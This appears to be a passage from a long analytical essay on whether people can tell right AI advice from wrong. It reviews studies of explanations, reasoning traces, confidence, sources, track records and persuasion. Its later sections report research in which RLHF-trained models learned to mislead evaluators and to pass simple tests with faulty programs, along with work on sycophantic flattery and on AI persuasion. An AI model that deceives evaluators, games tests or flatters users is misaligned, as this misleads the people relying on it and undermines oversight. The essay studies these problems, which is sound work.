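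By the same method, people would do better with no AI than with the bare diagnosis if the AI were right less than about 63% of the time. On these figures, any classifier good enough to be worth consulting would be even more useful with text. This is a stronger argument for explanations than the study's reputation suggests. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe that wrong advice did more damage than right advice did good, and that people benefited overall because the team had trained a very good model.

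The estimate assumes that the effects of right and wrong advice would stay the same however often the AI was wrong, but they probably wouldn't. People who caught an AI making several mistakes might start to doubt its explanations. A worse classifier would also make different mistakes, some of them easier to spot. The figures for wrong advice come from only two images per participant, or roughly 310 judgements for each kind of help, so the break-even point could be well above or below 58%.

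It also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose that following wrong advice did ten times as much harm as following right advice did good, as it might for someone with a bleed on the brain who is told to sleep it off. The break-even point would then be 65 ÷ 69.8, so an explanation that made people more willing to follow such advice would do harm on balance unless the adviser was right more than about 93% of the time.

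The use of GPT-4V is a further reason for caution, because language models have improved greatly since the lay participants took part in spring 2024. A better model might detect that the diagnosis it has to defend is doubtful, or it might defend it more skilfully. The instructions also told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may have made it sound more confident. A chatbot that explains its own answer could mention doubts, though it might not.

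### What physicians did differently

The physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of many different skin diseases and typed their three most likely diagnoses. The AI advice was right about 79% of the time. Without it, their first choice was correct in 11.5% of cases. The advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The diagnosis alone raised it most, by 25.8 points, and text from GPT-4V raised it least, by 17.7, although this difference could be due to chance.

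Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with it. Xuhai Xu, the study's lead author, told Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. That is plausible, but the physicians' results support it less than they appear to, because the physicians got so few diagnoses right on their own that wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Lay people's accuracy started at about 70%, so it could fall much further.

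A fairer comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers classed participants as "deferential" if the AI was also right in every case they got right. Deferential participants were more common among the students and among people who knew less about skin disease.

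Lay participants in the deferential group had been right 65.8% of the time without help, compared with 72.5% for the others. The researchers consider this a danger because the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. But the result is partly due to how deference was measured. Each lay participant saw only two images on which the AI was wrong, and someone who can't recognise a melanoma will often get both wrong without deferring at all. Deferring also made sense for many of them, since the classifier was right more often than they were.

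Experts with more specialised knowledge do seem to benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when the predictions came with explanations. But only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

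Xu and colleagues also varied whether people saw the AI's advice before or after forming their own judgement. Their abstract reports that seeing the advice first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, but over all images the order made no difference to final accuracy for either lay people or physicians. Among lay people, the share who were deferential was 8.4 points higher when the advice came first, but this difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with text from GPT-4V. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice. It may be one, but the figure is very uncertain because there were only about 20 physicians for each combination of explanation and order.

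### Explanations that make checking easier

The best argument for explanations is that they can reduce the time, effort and knowledge needed to check advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so gullibility and laziness alone don't explain why they accept wrong advice. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone, people will skip it and either trust the AI or ignore it. An explanation that makes checking much easier should therefore reduce overreliance.

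The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find the way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and some participants also saw an explanation of how to reach it. Finding a route through a large maze is slow, but checking a marked route is quick, because anyone can see whether it passes through a wall. As the researchers predicted, the explanation reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Explanations that took more work to follow helped less. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn more by being right. The researchers suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't make checking much easier.

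*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that an explanation helps people only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. A maze is an ideal case, because a lay person can check every step and a route that passes every check must be right. Medical explanations rarely allow this kind of verification. A lay person can check that a mole is lopsided, but that doesn't settle whether it is cancer.

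Pictures may let lay people do part of the checking. *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes a study that the two writers and their colleagues at Google published in *JAMA Dermatology*. The 2,345 participants were people in the United States who had looked for information about a skin problem in the past year (Practical Dermatology, *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study*, 2026). The researchers showed them photographs and medical histories from real cases and asked them to imagine that the cases were their own.

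A control group researched the cases with their usual tools, such as a web search. Another group used an AI prototype that showed three to seven possible conditions on cards, with textbook pictures, symptoms and treatments. The remaining participants used the same kind of cards, but dermatologists had secretly chosen the conditions instead of the AI.

With the AI's cards, 23% of participants correctly named the condition, compared with 8% of the control group. Part of the difference arose because more of them offered a name, 62% against 41%. Those who offered a name were also right more often, about 37% of the time with the cards and 20% without. Even with the dermatologists' list, which gave them suitable candidates, only 36% of all participants named the condition correctly.

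The AI's cards did not, however, bring a statistically significant improvement in people's decisions about what to do next. In the control group, 60% chose an appropriate next step, such as trying a home remedy or making an urgent appointment, compared with 63.5% with the dermatologists' list. People who used the AI's cards were slightly more likely than the control group to choose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would (30% against 27%). The cards described each condition in general terms and did not account for the severity of the case. A user could match her rash to a picture but had no similar way to check how soon she needed to see a doctor.

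Sayres and Liu also report a smaller study in which 110 people with skin problems of their own used an app of this kind and then saw a clinician. Many more could name their condition after using the app, though most still got it wrong. Participants relied heavily on comparing their skin with the textbook pictures. The clinicians, who could look at the app with the patient, found it helpful in 92% of cases. An explanation that lay people can't evaluate alone may still be useful if it gives them something to show someone who can.

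Google developed the tools in both studies. In the larger study, everyone who saw a diagnosis also saw pictures and information, so the study shows that the cards worked better than an ordinary search but can't separate the benefit of the pictures from the benefit of a short list of conditions that was often right.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent language models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Users often see the trace or a summary of it, which can look like a record of how the model reached its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such text helps people who can't solve the problem themselves.

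The researchers recruited high-school graduates online and showed each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the very difficult entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow the vocabulary but usually not enough to solve the problems. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

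One of the five groups of 25 saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards, or arguments both for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
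| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their data, people who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Their sensitivity (d′), calculated from the paper's table, was about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for two-sided arguments, 0.44 for one-sided arguments and 0.16 for the answer alone. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers call "false trust", was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%.

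The differences are small in absolute terms. People who saw two-sided arguments accepted seven fewer wrong answers, out of 96 in each group, than people who saw only the answer, and the main text reports no significance tests. The study gives some reason to think that any kind of explanation was better than none for these participants, but very little reason to rank one kind above another.

The ratings of helpfulness are better evidence of false trust. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Converting the published percentages back into counts gives a rough measure of the ratio in the odds formula, with "helpful" in place of "convincing". Participants found the one-sided argument helpful for 84% of the right answers and 82% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.02, so their feeling of having understood was practically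 no evidence that the answer was right. For full traces the figures were 62% and 51%, a ratio of about 1.2. That should have raised a reader's confidence from 50% to 55%, but participants accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful.

Participants did better when a trace failed to impress them. They accepted only 36% of those answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Perhaps some noticed repetition or contradictions in the reasoning. Kim and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, found that inconsistencies can reduce reliance on wrong answers. A polished argument lacks such clues, which may be why participants rated the one-sided arguments most helpful, even though a separate model wrote them without access to R1's reasoning.

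Half the answers were wrong, as in the hotel-review experiment, which favours anything that makes people more critical. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and participants had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did here, about 65% of their judgements would have been correct with two-sided arguments and 68% with one-sided ones. Someone who accepted every answer would have been correct 80% of the time. Two-sided arguments may still be better when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

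### Why the results differ

These experiments can seem to contradict each other because they asked people to check very different things. An explanation reduces overreliance when it shows the reader a flaw in a wrong answer, such as a maze route that runs through a wall. GPT-4V's account of a mole had no such flaw, because the signs it cited were often at least partly there. The long derivations in the reasoning traces probably fall in between, since a school-leaver can't follow all of the physics but may notice when a calculation goes wrong.

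The effect of an explanation also depends on whether people can see the alternatives. Similar photographs increased overreliance in the study by Xu and colleagues, while cards with pictures helped people name skin conditions in the study by Sayres and Liu. A likely reason for the difference is that the photographs in the first study all had the same diagnosis the AI had given. If the AI diagnosed melanoma, participants saw three melanomas and no harmless mole that might have looked just as similar. The cards showed several conditions side by side, so users could judge which matched best. Two-sided arguments allow a similar comparison in words.

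The measured benefit of an explanation also depends on what it is compared with. The Google researchers compared their cards with a web search, which often leaves people with no answer, so even a list of conditions that users followed blindly could have improved the results. Comparing an explanation with a bare prediction is a much harder test, because people who see only the prediction already get most of the benefit by following it. And when the AI is reliable, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people more likely to follow the AI, as Dave's score showed.

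Suppose the chatbot tells the man with the headache to lie down in a dark room, and explains that migraines cause severe pain and make people sensitive to light. Both statements are true, and he may recognise both symptoms, but a bleed can cause them too, so the explanation does little to rule one out. He would learn more from an explanation that mentioned how quickly the pain of a bleed peaks, because he could compare that with his own memory. If his headache peaked within a minute, he would have a reason to reject the advice to lie down.

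## Confidence, sources and track record as signs of reliability

People who can't evaluate a chatbot's reasons can still notice how sure it sounds, whether it links to sources, which organisation runs it and how its earlier advice turned out. Like a convincing explanation, each of these signs is useful only if it is more likely to accompany right answers than wrong ones. A confident tone fails this test if the chatbot uses it for every answer. A hospital's logo also appears with every answer, so it might show that the adviser is good in general, but it can't show which answers to doubt.

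### How sure the answer sounds

When a language model answers a question, it calculates how probable each possible next word is, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure its confidence. For a multiple-choice question, they compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. For a short answer, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability of the reply "true". Confidence measured like this can be a reasonable guide to whether the answer is right, but chatbot users normally see only the wording of the answer.

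*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this confidence the wording conveys. The researchers showed 301 US participants questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. They expected most participants to know too little to answer the multiple-choice questions unaided.

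Participants overestimated how often the models were right. The models' own probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than participants did, so the explanations did not convey all the relevant information in the models. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, partly because the researchers had deliberately included many on which the models were uncertain. People who based their estimates on a chatbot's performance on ordinary questions would have guessed too high, so the overestimate may be smaller in everyday use.

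In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations, combining three levels of stated confidence with three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. But when the stated confidence matched the model's measured confidence, people's estimates came closer to the truth and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. UC Irvine (2025), where the researchers work, reported Steyvers's view that developers could train chatbots to explain their answers so that users can gauge the uncertainty.

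A user cannot know whether a developer has done so. If a chatbot tells the man with the headache that he "most likely" has a migraine, the phrase could reflect a measured probability or just the usual way of writing such sentences.

People may not notice cautious wording. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to rate 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Eight answers had a confident tone and seven a tentative one, but participants generally considered the chatbot confident even when its tone was tentative. Seven answers carried a disclaimer, and its effect on whether people would seek a second opinion varied by scenario.

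Participants were much better at judging the advice itself. On average, 75% agreed that a right answer was accurate and only 23% agreed that a wrong one was. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better than participants in the experiments on hotel reviews or examination problems, probably because many people already know something about heartburn and fevers, and because everyone saw two right answers and one wrong one to each problem. They could therefore compare answers, which someone with a single answer can't do. The most convincing wrong answers were about the headache, which 36% of participants considered accurate, and chest pain, which 27% did, compared with 11% for heartburn.

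These results are only suggestive. Denecke and Gabarron judged which answers were accurate without asking a clinician, and the answers differed in several ways at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of tone. An AI system wrote the answers, and those meant to sound tentative may not have sounded very tentative. Steyvers and colleagues put an explicit statement of confidence at the start of each explanation, which readers are more likely to notice than a tentative tone.

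Peters and Scharlau's instruction to be sceptical failed, and general warnings have a weak record in other studies too. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people deal with false but plausible answers, and found that warnings about possible errors had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

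Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people spot errors in three tasks. For example, if the man were told that the chatbot often underestimates the danger of sudden headaches, he would have a reason to doubt this answer while still trusting what the chatbot says about his blood tests.

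### Links and contradictions

A link to a source may let a user check the answer, and its mere presence may be a good sign if right answers have links more often than wrong ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied both uses in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions of fact, law, health and arithmetic. In 9 of the 13 cases where ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, participants ended up agreeing with it. Across the whole study, there were 11 cases where someone reached the right answer although ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those the person had checked its sources.

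The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 American adults. Each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Before answering each question, they saw a response from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and nobody told participants this or gave them feedback. Theta gave some answers with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The last column below is the average of participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

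| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without links, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, as a useful sign of reliability should. Adding an explanation to the links reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

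Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, even those who looked at a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to look, so some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so.

Participants who ignored the links also did slightly better on wrong answers than participants who were given no links (24% against 19.5%). The reason is unclear, since they did not open the links, but the links' titles or addresses may have hinted that the answers were wrong.

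All of the links in the experiment led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate, but users can't count on that elsewhere. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of popular AI search engines that found many inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations with chatbots. Among answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and got a relevant reply, 31.9% mentioned research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The saved records may be missing some links that users saw, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, a language model can easily write "studies show" even when no such studies exist.

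Putting the evidence next to the answer makes checking easier. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online workers an AI system's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. Two documents the system had used were one click away in the same window. For each claim, participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. They overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whether the verdict was right or wrong and whatever level of certainty the system reported.

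The task probably encouraged this, because participants had to decide whether more research was necessary, whereas someone with a headache just wants to know what to do. In an early trial of the design, which asked whether the claims were true, people concentrated so much on the documents that they ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues found that participants used the documents less when they had a written explanation, and that participants with more trust in the system relied more on its explanations and less on the evidence. So the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict may also be the least likely to check it against the documents.

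Contradictions are a sign of error that users can spot without checking another source. Theta wrongly answered yes to a question about Brazil, then gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 3 of their 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right answers, so in this small set a contradiction always came with a wrong answer. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions helped, but about seven times in ten people either missed them or accepted the answer anyway.

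Contradictions can also appear between answers, as they did for the two participants with the headache in the study by Bean and colleagues. Either participant could have checked for a contradiction by describing his headache again in a new conversation. If the second answer contradicted the first, at least one answer had to be wrong. Matching answers would have been less informative, because the same model can easily repeat a mistake.

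### A familiar name

Many chatbots answer on behalf of an airline, an employer, a hospital or a government department, and users might reasonably expect the organisation to have checked what its chatbot tells people. Blanchard and colleagues found very little evidence on whether people question these chatbots less than they question other advisers, or whether they should. All 18 studies in their summary table examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined whether people tried to verify its answers, and only two examined whether people were sceptical of them. Most of the evidence comes from AI search, quizzes and simulated advice, not from organisations' own chatbots.

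An organisation's good reputation may have nothing to do with its chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot misled a customer although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible. The customer could therefore tell from the airline's name who was responsible for the answer, but not whether it was right. Liability may lead organisations to improve their chatbots, but compensation is of little use to someone who followed bad advice and stayed at home with a brain bleed.

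### Learning from an adviser's record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from an adviser's track record, the kind of evidence Goldman rated highest, over several conversations with an AI. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of their answers with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their minds.

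The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, where some participants talked to another person instead. The researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to say false things. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

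The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: feedback, AI adviser | 90% | 55% | not tested |
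| 4: feedback, human adviser | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 psychology students, ended with a question the students had felt very unsure about. When they received feedback, they relied less on an adviser that had been wrong, although 61% still accepted its answer after four errors in a row. The adviser's record made no difference when they received no feedback.

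In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. To make persuasion harder, they based the last conversation on the question that each student had most confidently got right, so the adviser was always wrong in that conversation. Without feedback, the model that had never been right persuaded 48% of students to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. The model with a perfect record persuaded 38%, but with only about 50 students in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

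The figures of 67% and 21% show that feedback taught students to tell a good adviser from a bad one. But two thirds of the students who had seen the adviser get everything right then followed it when it was wrong. An adviser that had been right four times out of four probably still deserved more trust than the students' own certainty, because across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A good record shows that an adviser is generally worth following, but people become less prepared for an occasional mistake as the record improves.

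Half of the students in this experiment saw only a one-line message giving the adviser's answer. With feedback, 25% followed that answer after a perfect record and 6% after an all-wrong one. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The record had much the same effect as it did in conversation, but far fewer students gave up a correct answer when the adviser couldn't argue for its own.

Four answers are also a very short record. Suppose a user thinks she is equally likely to have a chatbot that is right 95% of the time or one that is right 80% of the time. The better chatbot has about an 81% chance of getting four questions right in a row (0.95⁴), and the worse one has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). After four right answers, the odds that she has the better chatbot are only two to one. She would need 13 right answers in a row to be 90% sure, and she would have to find out the truth each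 time. The questions would also have to be similar to the one she cares about.

### People and machines as advisers

The fourth experiment recruited American adults online, and 263 of them served as decision-makers. Across the five conversations, they ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, they came to agree with GPT-5 83% of the time and with humans 50% of the time. GPT-5 had no track record at that point, so people's trust in it must have come from something else. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high and falls when people see errors, rather than building up as they see successes.

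A good record helped GPT-5 but made no clear difference for the human advisers. The researchers had told these advisers, who were ordinary participants, to defend an assigned answer, which nearly half the time was not the one they had chosen themselves. They often defended right answers with invented facts, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how people would weigh a chatbot's advice against a nurse's. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long, and Steyvers and colleagues had found that length alone makes answers more believable.

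Human advisers were less persuasive when they defended wrong answers. In the last conversation, they persuaded people 65% of the time when defending a right answer and 33% when defending a wrong one. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%, a smaller difference that fell just short of statistical significance. People seem to have difficulty arguing for something they believe to be false, which helps listeners.

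### When feedback comes late or never

Even without feedback, students in the third experiment noticed some errors. In the first four conversations, where they had strong opinions, the adviser persuaded them 81% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, but only 48% when it was wrong. Yet in the last conversation, students whose adviser had been wrong trusted it no less than students whose adviser had been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

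This ability to notice errors depended on how confident people were in their own view. Pooling the experiments, the researchers estimate that right answers were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than wrong ones when people had been 90% confident, but only about 1 point more when they had been 50% confident. People usually ask a chatbot because they aren't sure. Participants who said they knew a lot about physics or logic were no harder to mislead, although those who liked thinking hard about problems were somewhat more resistant.

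Feedback on the outcomes of real advice can be worse than no feedback. Since most sudden headaches are not caused by bleeds, users who learned from outcomes, as Jones and colleagues' students did, would come to trust a chatbot that told everyone to lie down over one that sent everyone to hospital. Outcomes are also a poor guide to advice about investments or careers, because they may take years to appear and depend on many other things. Published accuracy figures can avoid these problems if the testers compare the advice with what was right at the time.

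It is uncertain how far the results apply to such decisions. The participants who received no feedback were all students, so nobody knows whether other adults would have done better. Participants earned nothing for right answers, and they had five short conversations in a single session, while a regular user may have hundreds over several months. The puzzles were difficult and covered topics far from daily life, such as the smoothness of billiard balls, and most people know more about their own symptoms. The advisers were also deliberately defending assigned answers. A chatbot that makes an unintentional mistake might express some doubt, which would give its user more evidence for judging the answer.

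### Questioning the chatbot

A user without feedback can still ask the chatbot whether it is sure. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 28.7% of users' replies to a checkable claim or recommendation asked for support or disputed the answer. That is more than laboratory results might suggest, but the figure leaves out the last answer in each conversation, which may be the one the user acted on, and any checking outside the chat. The questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. A language model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer who checked samples of those labelled as checking or challenging agreed with about nine in ten of the labels.

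Asking follow-up questions doesn't seem to help much. Kim and colleagues had their 16 ChatGPT users repeat each task with follow-up requests, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or for reasons why the answer might be wrong. Participants gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose more often (19 cases) than it fell (8 cases).

The models in Jones and colleagues' experiments abandoned their assigned position in 8% of the conversations where it was wrong, and in only one of 1,467 where it was right. Nearly half of these cases came from a single puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, where the wrong answer was hard to defend. GPT-5 never abandoned its position in 702 conversations, so as models get better at following instructions, they may less often help users by giving up a wrong answer.

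But the researchers had told those models to stick to their answers, and ordinary chatbots often change theirs under pressure, according to research that Kim and colleagues cite. If the man with the headache asks "are you sure?" and the chatbot switches from advising rest to advising hospital, he knows that one answer is wrong but not which one. He should still go to hospital, because resting through an emergency is much worse than making an unnecessary trip.

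## When the adviser knows more than any judge

In most of the experiments described so far, somebody knew the right answer. The researchers who showed people photographs of skin knew which moles were cancers, and dermatologists could grade the AI's explanations. Lay people depend on such experts to test the systems they use and catch some of the mistakes. If an AI system outperforms the experts too, they are much less able to do this.

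Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time about whether a sudden headache needs hospital care, a doctor is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases they would disagree about 18 times, and a patient who always sided with the doctor would be wrong in about 14 of those. But to know that he should side with the chatbot, he would need to know how accurate it is, and measuring that requires a set of correct answers. For headaches, scans can supply most of them. For many other questions the only standard is expert opinion, and a chatbot that was better than the experts would be marked wrong whenever it disagreed with them.

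AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the supervision of systems that know more than their supervisors. They mainly study how developers can train and control such systems, but the judges in their experiments are often people who don't know enough to answer the questions themselves.

### Answers that win approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training rewards the chatbot for answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters can't spot a mistake, training rewards a wrong answer that looks right as much as a correct one.

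In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report an early experiment on whether this happens in ordinary training. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to evaluate the models' answers before and after training. In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

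The researchers used three training signals. Two were models of human ratings, one based on ratings of arguments about similar passages and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. The third was for programming, where they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because the students tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
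|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. After training with the first signal, the model gave answers in the reading task that evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the time, a higher error rate than random guessing would produce.

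The trained models were better at defending wrong answers. Before training, a model might start by arguing for one answer and end by arguing for the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, such as statistics, was more believable. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. In the odds formula, this kind of training brings the ratio closer to 1, because wrong answers become convincing too.

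The models were tiny by current standards, and the passages ran to about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), far more than most people can read in three minutes. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of approval. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people much less often. Developers can therefore avoid much of the problem in fields with an answer key, such as mathematics. Advice that nobody can mark reliably is harder, because human approval may be the best signal available.

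Much later work has studied a related problem called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes Sharma and colleagues' analysis of preference data from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers in 4–11% of cases, although the question gives them no new information. A man who writes "it's probably just a migraine, isn't it?" could get a worse answer than one who only lists his symptoms.

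### Persuasion without accuracy

A system can also become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

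The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching, with practice against the AI, didn't make the debaters significantly more persuasive. The coached debaters tied with the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of false claims a persuader made had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things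 up.

The effect extended to real money in another experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p.

These results show that people can't count on noticing when a persuasive system is wrong. They don't show that chatbots mislead people who ask for advice, because opinions on policy have no agreed right answer, the researchers had told the models to persuade, and some of the models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders did. Jones and colleagues found that being right added less to GPT-5's persuasiveness than to that of human advisers. They think the advantage of being right may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive.

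When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters a great deal for elections, but someone deciding whether to go to hospital will act long before the effect fades.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A model's written chain of reasoning helps readers judge its advice only if it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a chain of thought to a person thinking out loud, which often but not always gives some insight into their reasoning.

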